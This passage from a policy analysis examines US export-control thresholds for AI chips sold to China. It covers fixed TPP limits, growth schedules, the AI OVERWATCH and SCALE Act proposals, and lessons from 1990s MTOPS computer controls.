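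But the list does not show which machines a buyer could assemble from uncontrolled parts, and buyers' ability to do this was the main weakness of the limits by 2000. The list also depends on what owners choose to submit. Officials never tied a threshold to a rank, though they used the list as evidence when they set the first APP threshold. Tying AI chip thresholds to the list would work badly because the ranking, like APP, leaves out the lower-precision arithmetic used for AI.

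### A schedule of growth

Officials can also write future increases into the rule. Companies then know years ahead what they may buy, and nobody has to lobby for the next increase. The AI Diffusion Rule did this for validated companies, whose allowance in each country would have risen from the equivalent of 40,000 H100s in early 2025 to 320,000 in early 2027.

That is 2.8-fold growth a year, somewhat slower than the 3.3-fold annual growth in the world's AI computing capacity. By this comparison, BIS's forecast was reasonable, at least for two years. With world capacity growing 3.3-fold a year, the fixed national allowance would have fallen to about an eleventh of its original share of the world total in two years.

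If the forecast behind a schedule is wrong, the schedule will be too, and it may be harder to correct once companies have planned data centers around it. The Trump administration dropped the rule before this became an issue. It did not introduce another schedule, and the 12,000,000 limit of November 2026 is fixed. BIS is taking comments on the November 2026 rule until January 19, 2027, according to Morrison Foerster.

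### A number that never moves

The TPP threshold of 4,800 has stayed the same since October 2022, and American chips have moved further above it, as officials intended. The H100's TPP was 3.3 times the threshold, and the GB300's is 12.5 times the threshold. With a fixed threshold, officials don't need sales forecasts, and industry has nothing to negotiate over every six months.

However, officials have kept the number only by changing the conditions around it. They dropped the interconnect condition, added performance density, exempted most consumer chips, and then restricted memory bandwidth by letter. Keeping the number fixed also lets the gap grow without the government deciding how large it should be.

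Some senators wanted to put this approach into law. The SAFE Chips Act, introduced on December 4, 2025 (LegiPlex, *SAFE Chips Act of 2025*, 2025), would have kept the existing limits for 30 months. The H20 and AMD's comparable MI308 would have remained the best chips American companies could sell to China (Tom's Hardware, *Senators lobby for SAFE Chips Act*). President Trump announced the H200 sales four days after the bill was introduced.

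### The AI Overwatch Act

A later bill, the U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026), advanced further through Congress. Three Republican and three Democratic senators introduced it on April 30, 2026. It would create two classes of data center chip and define both by numbers in the statute.

A chip would be "covered" if BIS already controls it under 3A090 or related entries, or if it reaches either the TPP and density thresholds of October 2023 or the bandwidth limits of April 2025. Congress would be writing into law bandwidth limits that were unpublished and became known through a leaked letter. Every sale of a covered chip to a Chinese company would need a license, and BIS would have to send Congress the application and supporting analysis at least 30 days before approving it.

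A "restricted" chip would have a TPP of at least 21,000, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 21. The H200 meets neither test, with a TPP of 15,832 and a density of about 19.5. A single-die version of Nvidia's B200 would have a TPP of about 18,000. If that die is about the size of the H100's, the chip would have a density of about 22 and would be restricted. For chips first marketed after January 1, 2026, the restricted class starts at the much lower TPP and density levels of the covered class. This closes a gap in BIS's January rule, which has no cutoff date in its regulatory text.

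BIS could not change these numbers until 24 months after it and other agencies had sent Congress a national AI strategy. It would then need to consult two committees, update the strategy, win a majority vote of an interagency committee, and find no harm to national security. The delay would mainly hinder loosening, because BIS could apparently still add chips to the covered class by amending 3A090, whose listings the bill also covers. The bill has no similar provision for the restricted class, so a chip designed to stay below that class's limits could remain eligible for a license for two years or more.

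Tom's Hardware's *Congress wants veto power over Trump administration for AI chip exports* reported that the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced its own version soon after the H200 rule came out. By July, the measure was expected to go into the Senate's annual defense bill, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) from Senator Banks's office. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reported on December 3 that the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee had signaled his support for the first time.

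*US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the sponsors needed. The version for the defense bill would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and give Congress 30 days to block licenses for other advanced chips. As of December 4, leaders had not released the final text and Congress had not passed it.

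Two other bills are attached to the same package. The MATCH Act concerns chipmaking equipment, and the Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad. Officials also discussed tagging computers in 2000. According to Johnson, they worried that the buyer would have to cooperate and might tamper with the device, and that even a working monitor would not show what the computer was calculating. Location alone would still be useful now, because much of the concern is about chips that end up in the wrong country.

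### An index to China's best chip

In an August 2025 letter to Commerce Secretary Lutnick, John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on China, proposed tying the threshold to what China can make. He wanted to allow sales only of chips slightly better than the best that China produced in commercially relevant numbers. He argued against basing the threshold on American capabilities, such as by allowing sales of the fourth-best American chip (House Select Committee on China, 2025).

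His U.S. House bill, the *Semiconductor Controls Adjusted to Limit Exports Act* (2026), or SCALE Act, turns this into a formula. Each year the Commerce Department would measure Chinese chips by processing power, interconnect bandwidth and memory. The export limit could not exceed 110 percent of the performance of the best chip that a Chinese company designs and makes in China. To count, that chip would have to be in sustained production at a volume that could meet at least 25 percent of demand from China and other countries of concern.

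Moolenaar's limit resembles the lower bound in the 1995 Stanford study. Both assume there is little point in withholding what the buyer already has. Moolenaar also wants American chips to take sales from Chinese ones, so his limit is slightly above the best Chinese chip.

The formula would probably allow much less than the January 2026 rule does. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* rates Huawei's Ascend 910B chip at about a third of the H100's performance. If the 910B met the production test, the limit would be a TPP of about 5,800, and the H200's TPP would be nearly three times that. The H20 would pass on TPP but might fail on memory bandwidth.

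If no Chinese chip qualified, which is also possible, the government would deny every application. The legal publication Lawfare wrote that the January rule's volume cap would let China buy nearly 900,000 H200-equivalents, about twice the expected Chinese production in 2026, which implies Chinese output of around 450,000. If demand exceeded 1.8 million H200-equivalents, all Chinese chips combined would fail a 25 percent test.

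The bill also caps total computing power by having BIS presume denial of any license that would raise the AI hardware available to countries of concern, including through remote access, above 5 percent of what is in the United States. The earlier proposal, described in the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar Proposes New Framework to Keep China Dependent on AI*, set China's limit at 10 percent. The Institute for Progress estimate of American computing power implies that China's own production would add 2 to 5 percent as much computing power as the United States adds in 2026. Imported, smuggled and rented chips would probably put China over the cap already, leaving little room for the exports that Moolenaar wants to use against Chinese chipmakers.

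Officials would also have to estimate Chinese production, which Beijing and Huawei have reasons to conceal or exaggerate. An overestimate would be hard to undo, because the limit could not go down without a written finding of a specific security threat. The American Institute of Physics page *Semiconductor Controls Adjusted to Limit Exports (SCALE) Act of 2026* (2026) lists no action after the bill's introduction on April 15, 2026.

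### Will AI chip limits go the way of MTOPS?

According to Johnson, a classified government study warned in 1994 that advances in computing would seriously weaken export controls on computers by the turn of the century. The study was right, and the AI chip limits might weaken too, because hardware is improving at a similar rate and a fixed threshold should fail sooner than one that officials keep raising.

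One consumer product, Nvidia's RTX 4090 gaming card, has already passed the TPP threshold through ordinary progress, but Nvidia itself brought the card back under the limit by reducing its AI arithmetic performance. Laptops are still far below the threshold. Since 2024, Microsoft has required Copilot+ laptops to perform at least 40 trillion operations per second, normally 8-bit ones, which gives a TPP of about 320. That minimum would have to double nearly four times to reach 4,800, which would take six to eight years at recent rates. Even then, regulators could extend the exemption for products not intended for data centers.

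The supply chain is also easier to control than it was in the 1990s, when dozens of companies could put Intel processors into a server. Nvidia accounts for more than 60 percent of the world's AI chip computing power, and Google and Amazon for most of the rest, according to *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months*. TSMC makes Nvidia's chips, using machines that only a few companies supply.

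Judged by the number of units, AI chips look harder to control than the computers of the 1990s. Nvidia sells millions of them, far more than the numbers companies found difficult to track then. Faisal reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged to senators in December 2026 that computers containing its chips were being smuggled into China. But training a leading AI model takes tens of thousands of chips or more, whereas a handful of smuggled machines could give a weapons laboratory in the 1990s most of what it needed. The chips used for training are also housed in buildings with their own power supply, and there are far fewer buildings to watch than chips.

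Aggregation has returned in new forms, as Chinese companies rent foreign data centers and order workstation cards by the million. Shortages have limited the card purchases, and Nvidia expected to fill only about 1 percent of the orders. That limit could disappear if production caught up with demand.

Foreign supply is the more serious threat to the 4,800 threshold, which may already be too low by the test that officials used in the 1990s. Epoch AI found that Huawei's 910B had about a third of the H100's performance. If that ratio holds for TPP, the 910B's TPP is about 5,300, which is above the threshold. Epoch AI also found that the 910B cost about a third as much as the H100, so a Chinese buyer got about the same performance for the money. Huawei's chips are also Chinese designs, whereas the Indian computers of the early 1990s used Western processors.

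China makes too few AI chips. In 1998, William Reinsch argued that foreign suppliers mattered even if they sold China only four or five machines, but an AI developer gains little from five Huawei chips. Chinese factories are expected to make about half as many H200-equivalents as the January rule would have let the country import, so a limit on American chips still withholds a supply that China cannot replace. Chinese prices for H200 servers had tripled by October 2026, which also suggests a shortage.

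How long the TPP threshold remains effective depends more on manufacturing than on chip design. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* summarizes a September 2026 report that Huawei plans major gains in chip performance by 2030, but that American export controls limit its most important ways of achieving them. The threshold therefore relies on separate controls on chipmaking equipment, which the MATCH Act would tighten. The MTOPS limits had no such support. If China learns to make advanced chips in large numbers without foreign equipment, the TPP threshold will lose most of its effect, wherever BIS or Congress has set it.
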